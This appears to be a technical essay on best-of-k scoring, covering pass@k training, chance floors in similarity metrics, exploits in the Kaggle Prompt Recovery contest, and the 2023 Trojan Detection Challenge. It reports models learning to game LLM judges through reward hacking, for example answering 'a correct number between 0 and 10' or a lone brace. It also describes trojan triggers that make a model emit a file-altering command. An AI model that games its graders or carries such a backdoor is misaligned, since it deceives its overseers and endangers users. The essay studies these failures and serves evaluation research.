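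3. Weight each bin by the true probability P*(b) that the position falls in it. The total expected error is proportional to the sum of P*(b)/P(b) over the bins.
4. Minimise that sum while keeping the total of the P(b) at 1. The minimum is where P*(b)/P(b)² is the same in every bin, so P(b) is proportional to the square root of P*(b).

The exact-match formula pushes the distribution even closer to equal shares. With exact matching, the chance of missing an answer falls exponentially with the number of draws, so the designer can cover the likely answers almost completely and then use the remaining draws on the rest. A distance shrinks much more slowly as draws are added, so extra draws in a likely region remain useful for longer. Peng and colleagues found the same contrast in their lists of films, with square-root shares when values spread evenly over a range and equal shares when an item is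 either right or wrong.

The theorem requires N to be large and the true density to be smooth and confined to a finite range. Thiede and Brahma add that it holds in any number of dimensions as long as the expected distance to the nearest draw falls as 1/N, but that condition usually fails in more than one dimension. On a plane, halving the distance to the nearest point takes four times as many points. Repeating the last two steps with the slower rate gives an exponent of d/(d + 1) in d dimensions, which is 1/2 on a line, 2/3 on a plane and 10/11 in ten dimensions. On this calculation, the distortion nearly disappears for paths with many independent coordinates.

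Their own experiment with a ten-dimensional distribution conflicts with this result. The best exponent was close to 0.5 even for small N, which they too found surprising. It is therefore safest to claim the square root only for one dimension.

The experimental support is good in one dimension. Thiede and Brahma drew 50,000 true values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They drew 256 guesses from the same density raised to various powers and measured the average distance from each true value to its nearest guess. The best power was 0.5, to within the resolution of the search, so the guesses with the lowest error had a standard deviation of about 1.41, 41% larger than that of the true values. In a further test with fewer guesses, the best power was higher, which means that smaller sets of guesses should be less spread out.

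That experiment finds the optimum by search and doesn't show whether training reaches it, so they also trained a small neural network on an artificial dataset with N = 128. The network got stuck in poor solutions unless N started low and rose during training. The distribution it learned was visibly too wide. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from the true distribution was 0.128, and squaring the learned distribution reduced this to 0.019.

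For real traffic, they used 45 minutes of vehicle positions from a stretch of the I-80 motorway. They trained a model with N = 100, then searched for the power that, applied to its predictions, made the recorded positions most probable. If the model had learned the square root of the true distribution, the best power should be 2. It was 1.88 for the first time step, 2.12 for the second and third, and 2.00 for all three together. On held-out data, the correction raised the average log-likelihood of the true position at the third step from −5.50 to −5.12, or about 1.5 times the probability density.

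The match with the one-dimensional theory is surprising, since positions on a road have two dimensions. Most of the uncertainty about a car on a motorway may be about its speed, which could explain the match. There was also no comparison with a model trained differently, so some of the excess spread could have another cause.

The evidence from pedestrian forecasting is weaker. Social-GAN, a well-known model, is trained partly on the best of N guesses and partly on a second objective that should lead to the true distribution. On recordings from a street corner, sharpening its predictions again improved the likelihood at the first two time steps, where the best powers were 2.50 and 1.63. At the third step the best power was below 1, and Thiede and Brahma conclude that the model had not learned the distribution well enough there for a correction to make sense. The correction also failed on harder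 pedestrian datasets.

### Choosing paths to suit the score

A designer can also keep the model unchanged and change how it produces its k paths. In *Likelihood-Based Diverse Sampling for Trajectory Forecasting*, Ma, Inala and colleagues (2020) added a small network that generates all the paths together, so the draws are no longer independent. Its training objective favours paths with high likelihood under the original model and a large distance between the two closest endpoints.

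On nuScenes, which contains recorded city driving, the original model had a minADE of 4.01 with one path. CoverNet, which chooses from a fixed set of paths, did worse at 4.73. With five paths, CoverNet did better, with an error of 2.14 compared with 2.86 for the original model's independent draws. The added network lowered the original model's error to 2.06 with five paths, and from 2.19 to 1.66 with ten.

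Both parts of the objective mattered. Without the term for distance between endpoints, the five-path error was 5.95, because the paths were nearly all the same. Without the term for likelihood, it was 8.06, and the paths were far apart and mostly implausible. The added network also reduced the 20-path error on Forking Paths from 148.0 to 98.6. In that dataset, several people each steered a simulated pedestrian onward from the same starting scene, and the error was measured against all of their continuations. This is better evidence than a result on nuScenes, where each scene has only one recorded future and a model could do well by repeating paths close to it.

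Some of the gain probably comes from repairing a faulty model. As an illustration, Ma and colleagues trained a model on a junction where 90% of cars turn right and 10% go straight. None of 100 independent draws from the model went straight. If the model had learned the 10% rate, that would happen in only about one of every 38,000 sets of 100 draws, so the failure came mainly from what the model had learned rather than from independent sampling.

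In *Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization*, Distelzweig, Kosman and colleagues (2024) optimised the score directly. They pooled 120 weighted path proposals from 12 models, treated the pool as their beliefs, and adjusted k paths by gradient descent to minimise the expected minADE. This is the fixed-list objective of the previous section with distance in place of similarity. The resulting paths don't have to match any of the proposals.

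| How the paths were chosen from the same pool | minADE, k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the models' probabilities | 5.16 | 1.79 | 1.22 |
| At random, according to the probabilities | 3.30 | 1.70 | 1.26 |
| The k most probable | 3.31 | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| One from each of k clusters | 3.26 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Clusters, after removing near-duplicates | 2.81 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
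| Minimising expected minADE | 2.81 | 1.18 | 0.89 |

Ignoring the probabilities is by far the worst method with one path, but with ten it beats both methods that use the probabilities without checking for duplicates. A forecaster who ignores which futures are most likely therefore scores better than one who submits the ten most likely. Picking the most probable paths even got worse as Distelzweig and colleagues added models to the pool, because several models would propose the same path and it would fill several slots.

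The last row has the lowest or tied-lowest error at every k, but its advantage over clustering is small. The best single retrained model had a ten-path error of 0.95, so most of the drop from 1.34 to 0.89 only makes up for a bad way of combining models. The method also optimises each column separately, so the error of 2.81 is for a path chosen to stand alone and doesn't show how accurate a typical path in the ten-path set would be.

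### Whether best-of-N rewards variety or punishes it

Ma and colleagues say that minADE and minFDE tend to reward sets of paths that are both diverse and realistic. Thiede and Brahma's theorem implies that these scores favour paths that are too spread out. By contrast, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue in *MGF* that a best-of-N score harms diversity, because it ignores every path except the closest and so encourages models to concentrate their predictions around the most likely path.

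Their own model, Mixed Gaussian Flow, starts from a mixture of typical movements, such as walking straight or turning left, whereas earlier models of its type start from a single bell curve. They measured variety as the average distance between pairs of paths in the same set, which doesn't depend on the path the person actually took. They then tested the model on the ETH/UCY pedestrian data, adding its parts one by one and generating 20 paths per person.

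| Model | Best-of-20 error (m) | Average distance between paths (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Single bell curve | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Adding clustering of the predicted paths | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Adding the mixture of movements | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Letting training set the width of each part of the mixture | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| Adding a best-of-N training objective | 0.21 | 1.19 |

The fourth row supports their argument. Training produced narrower widths than the designers had set by hand, and the error fell as the paths moved closer together. Other results in the table count against it. The mixture more than doubled the distance between paths and still reduced the error. Training directly on the best of N widened the predictions, when it should have narrowed them if the argument were right. The same pattern appears on their other dataset, SDD.

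The comparison with other models also fits the view that the score rewards variety. Mixed Gaussian Flow and AgentFormer predicted the most varied paths on average and were among the models with the lowest errors. Social-GAN and Social-STGCNN had about half as much variety or less, and roughly two to three times the error. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

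The formula for independent draws makes this disagreement easier to resolve. For any beliefs and any k there is a best amount of spread, and a model's score improves as it moves towards that amount, whether by narrowing widths that are too large or by spreading out twenty versions of the same path. In the example with three answers, the best distribution was more concentrated than the beliefs at k = 2 and much flatter at k = 10. Pairwise distance has no such optimum and keeps growing as the paths become absurd, as happened when Ma and colleagues removed the likelihood term. At k = 20 most forecasting models seem to have had too little useful variety, so in practice the score has mostly favoured more of it. Chen, Cao and colleagues are right that the score doesn't measure variety, but it also doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities match its beliefs.

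### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a task with probability s on each attempt, its pass@k on that task is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. The benchmark averages this value over tasks, but the true s for each task is unknown.

A single draw of k programs gives only a 0 or a 1 for each task. The Codex team's solution in 2021, now standard, was to draw a larger number n of programs and count the c that pass. The estimate for the task is

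$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs, taken from the n, that contain no passing program. Each possible group is a fair sample of k programs, so the estimate is right on average. If 4 of 32 programs pass, for example, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.70.

Computing 1 − (1 − s)⁸ with 4/32 as the value of s gives 0.66, but estimates made this way are too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ flattens as s rises, so overestimating s raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers the result.

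A high average pass@1 doesn't guarantee a high pass@k. In an experiment described below, a model solved competition mathematics problems in 70% of its attempts. If it had a 70% chance on every problem, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 99.99% of the time. Its actual pass@8 was 84%, because its failures were concentrated on problems it almost never solved.

### Training language models for pass@k

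Reinforcement learning can improve a language model on tasks with a checker by making the sampled answers that the checker marks correct more probable. The usual objective is pass@1, which can leave a model badly suited to repeated attempts. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that when training maximises pass@1 on mathematics problems, the pass rate for a large number of attempts gets worse as training continues. It estimated the probability the model gave to its most probable answer on each problem. This probability was very high for many problems, but only some of those answers were correct. When such an answer is wrong, repeated sampling mostly yields the same wrong answer. This resembles the first row of the table for three answers, where all the probability is on one answer and ten draws do no better than one.

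Researchers have therefore begun to train models on pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), by Walder and Karkhanis, replaces the average reward of a set of answers with the expected best reward in the set, and reports that this keeps the model's output varied and so solves more problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) uses the name max@K for the version with partial credit, which is a best-of-k score with a similarity measure, used as a training objective. The paper contributes a less noisy way to estimate the direction in which training should move the model.

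The new objective changes how much each question counts. The derivative of 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ is k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹, so a question that the model solves with probability s has k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ times the influence it would have in ordinary training. With k = 8, the multiplier is 5.6 for a question that the model solves 5% of the time, 0.06 at 50%, and less than a millionth at 90%. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes the multiplier as k times the probability that k − 1 attempts all fail. The same quantity determined the best q above, because an attempt helps only when the others miss.

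In practice, training estimates the multiplier from a limited number of answers. The estimate drops to zero once fewer than K − 1 of them are wrong, because any K answers then include at least two correct ones, so no single correct answer determines whether the group succeeds. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and K is 8. If 10 are correct, the question contributes nothing more to training, although a user who asked once would still get a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

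This explains why pass@1 might stop improving on such questions, but pass@1 could also fall. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that a fall is puzzling at first, because a higher chance of success on any single question raises both pass@1 and pass@k. They argue that because the model uses the same parameters for every question, a change that helps on one can hurt on another. If changes that help on the hard questions hurt on the rest, giving the hard questions more weight in training can lower overall pass@1.

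The example with three answers is an extreme case of this, in which a model cannot tell apart a thousand questions, of which 700 have answer A, 200 have answer B and 100 have answer C. Making C more probable must make A or B less probable. If the model initially answers in those proportions and trains with k = 10, each question with answer C gets about 20,000 times the weight of one with answer A. Training therefore shifts probability away from A, and the accuracy of a single answer falls.

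Barakat and colleagues looked for the conflict in real models by comparing the training directions for hard and easy competition mathematics problems from MATH. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the average direction pointed towards higher pass@1 when all problems had equal weight, but towards lower pass@1 under the pass@k weights. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal more strongly, although only 29 of its 656 problems were hard. The problem sets excluded problems of medium difficulty, which probably exaggerated the contrast compared with the full collection.

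They also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, to maximise pass@8. Each of five runs used 2,000 training problems, and they tested the model on 500 others, sampling 32 answers per problem.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Agreement between the two training directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
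| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

The last column is the cosine between the directions for pass@1 and pass@8, which is 1 if they are the same and negative if they conflict. Pass@8 rose by 1.65 points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a margin of about half a point, so a user who can check eight answers gains slightly less than a user who wants one loses. Each run is compared with its own starting point rather than with a run trained on pass@1, so further training of any kind could have caused some of the loss. It is less likely to explain all of it, because the cosine turned negative while pass@1 was falling.

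The same trade-off appears in other work. Barakat and colleagues cite Walder and Karkhanis's code-generation results, where training for pass@k could lower pass@1 while substantially raising scores for higher k. Walder and Karkhanis's own paper, *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, concludes that the method ultimately yields stronger models. The two assessments are compatible if the user has a reliable checker and enough time and money for k attempts. Barakat and colleagues note that many deployments have limited time or money, or lack a reliable checker for some questions, so the first answer has to be good.

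The same theory also shows when the trade-off can be avoided. If no question's training direction opposes the average direction for pass@1, a small enough training step for pass@k can't reduce pass@1, and both measures can improve. Hard questions whose solutions teach methods that are useful elsewhere would have this effect. But if the questions that oppose the average are all harder than the rest, the directions for pass@1 and pass@k conflict once k exceeds some threshold. A designer who needs both measures could begin with a large k, to find solutions to hard problems, and later lower it towards k = 1, where every question has the same weight again.

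### When there are few possible answers

Pass@k also stops being meaningful when a model can guess. With m possible answers, a model that picks one at random each time has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. On a four-option multiple-choice test, this is 25% for one attempt, 90% for eight and 99% for sixteen. A model that always answers 70% of the questions correctly and always gives confident wrong answers to the rest scores 70% at any k, so it ranks well below the guessing model at k = 8.

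Random guessing can still succeed when there are more possible answers, but it needs more attempts. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing solves 0.1% of its problems with one attempt but 64% with 1,024. By contrast, a random string of characters has almost no chance of being a working program, so a large k is much safer in coding benchmarks with thorough unit tests.

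Training on pass@k has the same weakness. On the four-option test with k = 64, a model that guesses evenly already gets nearly the maximum reward, and the multiplier k(1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ is less than a millionth of its value in ordinary training. Once the model has learned to guess at random, training therefore barely pushes it towards the right answer.

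## What the similarity measure gives away: chance overlap and answers close to everything

Random guessing works on an exact-match test only when there are few possible answers. A similarity measure removes that limit because a wrong guess can still earn credit. Two unrelated sentences may share common words, and two instructions to rewrite a text share most of their structure. The chance floor is the score a contestant gets this way without knowing anything about the particular question. Under best-of-k scoring, this floor rises with k.

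### How the chance floor grows with k

Suppose the similarity between an unrelated guess and the truth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, and the guesses are independent. The best of k guesses is below some value t only if all of them are, which has probability (t/0.2)ᵏ. The expected best similarity is therefore

$$\int_0^{0.2}\left[1-\left(\frac{t}{0.2}\right)^k\right]dt=0.2\times\frac{k}{k+1}$$

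An ignorant contestant's score is 0.100 with one guess, 0.167 with five and 0.190 with twenty. Twenty guesses nearly double the score, but no number of guesses can raise it above 0.2.

The floor grows much faster when chance similarity is usually zero and occasionally large. If one unrelated guess in twenty earns 0.3 and the rest earn nothing, a single guess averages only 0.015. The expected best of twenty is 0.3 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or 0.192, almost the same as in the first example. An organiser who measured the chance score with one guess per question would think this floor negligible. A contestant can beat independent guessing by choosing guesses that earn the 0.3 on different questions. If no two of the twenty earn it on the same question, one of them earns it on every question.

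### Short texts and smoothed BLEU

BLEU without smoothing (the small addition to the counts mentioned earlier) behaves like the second example, because unrelated texts rarely share a run of four words. One smoothing method adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of runs, for runs of two words or more. The table shows the resulting scores for guesses that are as long as the truth but share only a word such as "the", or a pair such as "of the", with it.

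| Words in each text | Smoothed BLEU with one word in common | With one two-word run in common |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

In a short text, one shared word is a larger fraction of the total, and the 1 added by smoothing has more effect. A four-word guess has only one run of four words, so its smoothed four-word precision is 1/2 even when that run doesn't match.

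The floor also depends on the smoothing method. If the software replaces each zero count with 0.1, a guess that shares one word in eight scores 0.03 rather than 0.14, so two contests that both report BLEU can have quite different floors. A contestant with spare guesses can exploit a high floor by using different common word pairs in different guesses. This matters for the 2023 trojan contest, which allowed twenty guesses at each set of short phrases and where the best recovery scores were close to chance.

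Shared structure can raise chance scores far more than common words can. *StyleRec* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on recovering an instruction from a sentence and its rewritten version. In one case the true instruction was "Please change the sentence by using a mother's style", and the model gave the same sentence with "son's" in place of "mother's". Eight of the nine words match, so token F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the guess's words found in the truth and the share of the truth's words found in the guess, is 0.89. BLEU would be 0.75 without smoothing. Someone who knew the template and picked a family role at random would usually score as well.

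Embedding similarity compares meanings instead of words, but it can also give high scores to poor matches. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), a study of recovering hidden instructions from a model's replies, notes that BLEU is very sensitive to the length of the guess and relies mainly on embedding similarity. Liu and colleagues used the cube of the cosine between two embeddings, which gave the "son's style" answer 0.95. When the true instruction asked for a doctor's style, an answer about "cultural exchange and innovation" still scored 0.70, from a cosine of about 0.89 before cubing.

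### The Prompt Recovery contest

A contest in early 2024 showed how much this floor can be worth. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gave contestants texts paired with versions rewritten by Gemma, a family of open language models from Google. Contestants had to recover the instruction given to Gemma, such as "Convert this into a sea shanty". *LLM Prompt Recovery*, a contestant's account (Roschild.Rui, 2024), reproduces the rules. There were more than 1,300 test texts, and contestants received only one worked example.

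Each entry contained one answer per text, so k was 1. Kaggle converted the answer and the true instruction into embeddings with the sentence-T5 model, cubed the cosine similarity between them, and averaged the results. According to the rules, cubing was meant to reduce the "generous score given by embedding vectors for incorrect answers".

Contestants soon found that they could do well by submitting the same sentence for every text. They called this generic answer, like M in the earlier worked example, a mean prompt. The best-known one began "Please improve this text using the writing style" and then asked for the same meaning in a different tone. All but the last row of this table come from one contestant's write-up, *Solution Summary*, and his earlier notes, *01 Business Understanding*. The public leaderboard was visible during the contest, and the private one decided the final ranking.

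| Entry | Public score | Private score |
|---|---|---|
| The original text itself, as the answer | 0.38 | – |
| "Improve the text to this." for every text | 0.60 | – |
| The best-known mean prompt for every text | 0.63 | – |
| Joined answers from four fine-tuned models | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| The same answers with the mean prompt appended | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Top team | – | about 0.72 |

The last figure is inferred from *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition*, another team's report. That team scored 0.657, which was 0.059 behind the top team, so the top score was about 0.716. These are probably private scores, because the team placed in the top 3.4% and Roschild.Rui reports that 0.657 on the private leaderboard placed 81st of 2,175 teams, or in the top 3.7%. A later listing, clist.by's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024), gives the second-placed team's score as 0.71.

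Comparing 0.63 with 0.716 therefore mixes scores from two leaderboards, but this probably matters little. The two entries with scores on both leaderboards did only 0.01 better on the private one, and *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024), by the same contestant, puts the uncertainty of a leaderboard score at about 0.02. If the mean prompt scored 0.63 on both, the top team closed less than a quarter of the gap between that fixed sentence and a perfect score. In the clist.by listing, the team in 468th place scored 0.63.

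Scores like these are hard to interpret without the score of the fixed mean prompt for comparison. *Advancing Prompt Recovery in NLP* (2024) uses the same metric to compare language models, with scores from 0.48 to 0.61, and presents the highest as a significant improvement. If its test data resembled the contest's, the best model scored lower than the mean prompt.

### Why one sentence can be close to everything

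Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* gives an example from the contest's scoring model. When the true instruction is "Convert this text into a sea shanty", a guess that replaces "Convert" with "Transform" scores 0.97. But "Convert this text into song lyrics" scores 0.61, and "Make this text better" scores 0.62. A contestant who correctly worked out that the text had become a song would have scored slightly higher with the vague answer.

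Yüksel, who finished 11th, measured the average similarity of each sentence in a varied pool to all the others, and found that vague instructions often had higher averages than specific ones. The geometry of embeddings makes this possible. Scale every embedding to length 1, so that the cosine between two of them is their dot product. The average cosine between an answer u and the possible truths t₁, …, tₙ is then

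$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u\cdot t_i=u\cdot m$$

where m is the average of the truths' embeddings. This is highest when u points in the same direction as m, and its value is then the length of m. If there are many truths, and two of them have an average cosine of c, that length is about √c.

For example, suppose c is 0.7. A randomly chosen possible instruction gets an average cosine of 0.70, while an answer at the centre gets 0.84. Ignoring variation around these averages, the scores after cubing are 0.34 and 0.59. If an embedding makes all instructions fairly similar, an answer at the centre therefore gets a lot of credit even if it is never correct.

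### What cubing the similarity changed

Cubing should have discouraged generic answers. The cube rises more steeply as the cosine approaches 1, so of two sets of guesses with the same average cosine, the more variable set scores higher. *Iteration 6. Few shot prompt engineering* (2024) gives the extreme case, in which cosines of 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.125 after cubing, while cosines of 1 and 0 average 0.5. A specific guess that is right half the time and otherwise scores 0 therefore averages four times the score of a generic answer whose cosine is always 0.5.

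But cubing made only a small difference to whether hedging was worthwhile in this contest, because most cosines were in a much narrower range, where the cube is closer to a straight line. Suppose a generic answer has a cosine of 0.85 with every truth, and a specific guess has 0.98 if it is right and 0.78 if it is wrong. Without cubing, the specific guess scores better on average if it is right more than 35% of the time. With cubing, the threshold is 30%. If the three cosines were instead 0.5, 1 and 0, cubing would lower the threshold from 50% to 12.5%.

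The notes contain a similar conclusion about an early entry that used Mixtral, a much larger model than most contestants needed. It scored 0.52, while "Improve the text to this." scored 0.60. Cubing does not penalise variable guesses, so Mixtral must have scored lower because its guesses were less similar to the true instructions.

### Strings that raised similarity without meaning anything

The text closest to the centre can be nonsense. Yüksel filled ten positions one at a time, trying every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the model's vocabulary and keeping whichever gave the highest average similarity to a pool of instructions. A second pass repeated the search from the first position. One result was "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which had a higher average similarity than any natural sentence.

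*Prompt Recovery Challenge* describes another team's attempt to rely on this approach entirely. The team generated thousands of nearly random sentences a minute and kept about 0.5% of them, choosing a set whose similarities matched known leaderboard scores. They then searched for the string with the highest average similarity to that set by repeatedly making random changes to the best strings and keeping the improvements. They submitted the same string for every text and came 12th on the public leaderboard and 13th on the private one, out of 2,175 teams. The private score was only about half a percentage point lower, so the string had not just fitted the public test data.

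The same team also tried to use information about the questions by sorting its sentences into 13 groups and finding a separate string for each. These strings scored 1% to 8% better than the general one within their own group and 1% to 8% worse outside it. The team could identify the right group from the two texts about 40% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing, but it needed to reach 60% before the score improved meaningfully. The contest therefore did not reward partial knowledge of what the instruction was about.

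The winning team appended a meaningless suffix to its model's predictions. payanotty (2024), in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, describes the suffix as a few English fragments followed by "lucrarea", Romanian for "the work", repeated several times. It raised the score by up to 0.05, more than half the gap between the mean prompt's score and the top score. The teams placed second to fifth and tenth used the same word.

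The trick depended on the token that sentence-T5 uses to mark the end of a text. In one version of the software, adding extra copies of this token to an answer raised its similarity to the true instruction. Kaggle used another version, which treated a typed end marker as ordinary characters, so the winners searched for an ordinary string with an embedding close to the marker's. They found a Romanian word, and Liu and colleagues also report that its embedding is almost identical to the marker's. Every true instruction ends with the marker, so an answer full of near-copies of it resembles all of them a little more. Neither the winners nor Liu and colleagues explain why the word has this embedding.

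The way sentence-T5 combines tokens may also have helped. payanotty points out that it averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a text, and suggests, as a guess, that joining two answers roughly averages their embeddings. Suppose two answers each have a cosine of 0.85 with the truth and 0.90 with each other. The average of their embeddings has a cosine with the truth of

$$\frac{0.85+0.85}{\sqrt{2+2\times 0.90}}=0.872$$

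and the score after cubing rises from 0.61 to 0.66, although neither answer is any better than before. In practice, the gains were smaller. Joining four predictions from one model raised the public score in *Solution Summary* from 0.62 to 0.64.

A better embedding model might not fix this. Liu and colleagues avoided sentence-T5 partly because of "lucrarea", but the model they chose instead gave 0.70 to the answer about cultural exchange. Yüksel expects stronger models to make such strings harder to find, but thinks there will still be a central region for contestants to aim at.

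### Several answers inside one response

Joining predictions also gets around a limit of one answer per question. A language model that isn't sure which of five cities is correct can name all five in one sentence. Exact match gives this answer no credit, but *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in Indonesian languages, counts an open answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the output. Under this rule, a list of twenty cities gets the same credit as twenty separate guesses under an exact-match best-of-20 score, and the rule doesn't limit the list's length. *LoraxBench* is concerned instead that the rule may be too strict, because it rejects correct answers with different wording. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in models that handle images and text, warns that such matching inflates scores when a model merely mentions the reference answer while reasoning.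 It mainly uses a language model to judge responses, and any response longer than 500 words automatically scores zero.

Token F1 gives a list only partial credit. If m one-word candidates include the right one, the share of correct words in the response is 1/m and the share of the reference found is 1. The score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac{1}{m}\times 1}{\frac{1}{m}+1}=\frac{2}{m+1}$$

or 0.67 for two candidates, 0.33 for five and 0.10 for twenty. A list can still be worthwhile. If the two likeliest answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.26, naming the first earns 0.30 on average, and naming both earns 0.37. But the gain has a limit. The m candidates together are at most m times as likely to include the truth as the best one alone, so the expected score can never be more than 2m/(m + 1) times as high, which is always less than double.

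A pass mark removes this protection. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes a test that counts any response as correct if its token F1 is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a list of five one-word candidates that included the right answer would count as fully correct.

BLEU penalizes lists more heavily. A response that contains the correct eight-word phrase and a wrong one with no words in common scores 0.44, less than half what the correct phrase would score alone. The brevity penalty doesn't apply, but the extra words lower the precision for every length of run.

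### How language-model judges treat hedged answers

Benchmarks increasingly use another language model to decide whether an answer matches the reference. There seems to be no published controlled test of how often these judges accept a list of plausible candidates. The available measurements cover vague or empty answers, and they show that a generic answer can score well with a judge too.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on models that work with images and text, describes early experiments with a badly designed grader. After more than 500 rounds of training, the model learned to answer counting problems with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some language-model graders gave this a high reward. The phrase covers eleven possible answers without listing any of them, and it does not depend on the picture.

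*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured how often seven judges accepted worthless answers to 471 mathematics problems. One judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specially trained to check answers, accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of them and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. The model its developers started from accepted these on only 13% and 37%. Yet the specially trained judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to what a judge will accept from a contestant trying to exploit it. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems, so the weakness is not inevitable.

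Lyu and colleagues then trained a small model using only these judges for reward, after adding some of the worthless answers to its earlier training data. The model came to exploit at least one of them in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only answer in its batch that the judge accepts, so training reinforces it more strongly.

Judges can also give an answer credit just for being on the right topic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies the errors of judges that check answers against a list of criteria. In some cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or only addressed the same broad subject. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, allowed about seven times as much exploitation as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was similar.

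### Grading instructions that rule out lists

A judge's instructions can specify how to grade lists of answers. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tells the judge to allow extra details but reject a response that gives several possible answers for the same thing without choosing one. *Cortex* (2026) conveys the rule through examples. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is wrong, and so is a response that repeats the two correct names over and over.

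Questions with several correct answers need a different rule, because a list may be the right response. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the judge accepts a response to such a question only if every distinct answer in it is correct. The response may leave out some correct answers, whereas *Cortex* marks the incomplete answer "Malia" as wrong. Both rules penalize wrong extra answers, which a best-of-k score never does.

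By contrast, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the judge to accept an answer that matches any reference, even if it is longer or includes additional explanation. This is sensible for wordy answers, but it gives little guidance on an answer that names the correct city along with four others.

Some evaluations try to reduce the response to a single answer before scoring it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) tells the judge to consider only the final answer. *ScalableRAG* (2026) uses one model call to extract the final answer and another to compare it with the reference. Either method prevents a model from getting credit for a candidate it rejected. If the response contains no single final answer, the extracted text may still be a list, so the judge also needs a rule against lists.

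The judges in *Why Don't You Know?* agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. This is good evidence that such instructions work on the answers models ordinarily give, but weaker evidence that they work on answers from a model trained to exploit the judge, since a judge that was also about 98% accurate on ordinary answers accepted a lone brace 63% of the time.

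## The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023: twenty guesses per target

The Prompt Recovery contest allowed one answer per text. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 allowed twenty guesses per question and gave partial credit. The best teams' scores for recovering the true answers were about the same as random sentences would have received.

A trojan is behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a chosen phrase, the trigger. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, give the example trigger "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." The contest's model responds to this harmless-sounding sentence with a command that alters a system file. Anyone who let the model operate a computer's command line could run that command without noticing. The contest took place at NeurIPS, a large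 annual machine-learning conference. According to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, the aim was to improve methods for detecting hidden functionality in language models.

### The task and its two scores

The organisers took a model from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and trained 1,000 trojans into it. Each of 100 target strings (the outputs that the trojans produce) had ten triggers. Contestants received the altered model, the original model, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 targets. One version of the contest used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and another used one with 6.9 billion.

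For each target, contestants submitted 20 guesses at its ten triggers. Each guess could be 5 to 50 tokens long, according to CodaLab, the website that hosted the contest.

The first of the two scores, recall, is a best-of-20 score with BLEU as the similarity measure, averaged over each target's ten triggers and then over the targets.

The name "recall" is misleading because it usually means the share of true items that a method finds. By that definition, a recall of 0.17 would mean that a team had found 136 of the 800 triggers, but a team in this contest could reach 0.17 without finding any. Maloyan (2026), one of the entrants, warns against reading the score this way in the thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*.

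The second score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures how well the guesses make the model produce the target. The software gives each guess to the model and lets it write as many characters as the target contains. It then compares each output with the target using BLEU and averages the results over all the guesses. The organisers had planned to require an exact match, but one of them, Mantas Mazeika, announced the change to BLEU when the contest opened. BLEU gives some credit for outputs that are only partly right.

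The ranking used the mean of recall and REASR, and recall broke any ties.

Guesses therefore outnumbered true triggers two to one, and, as with any best-of-k score, a guess that matched nothing did not lower recall.

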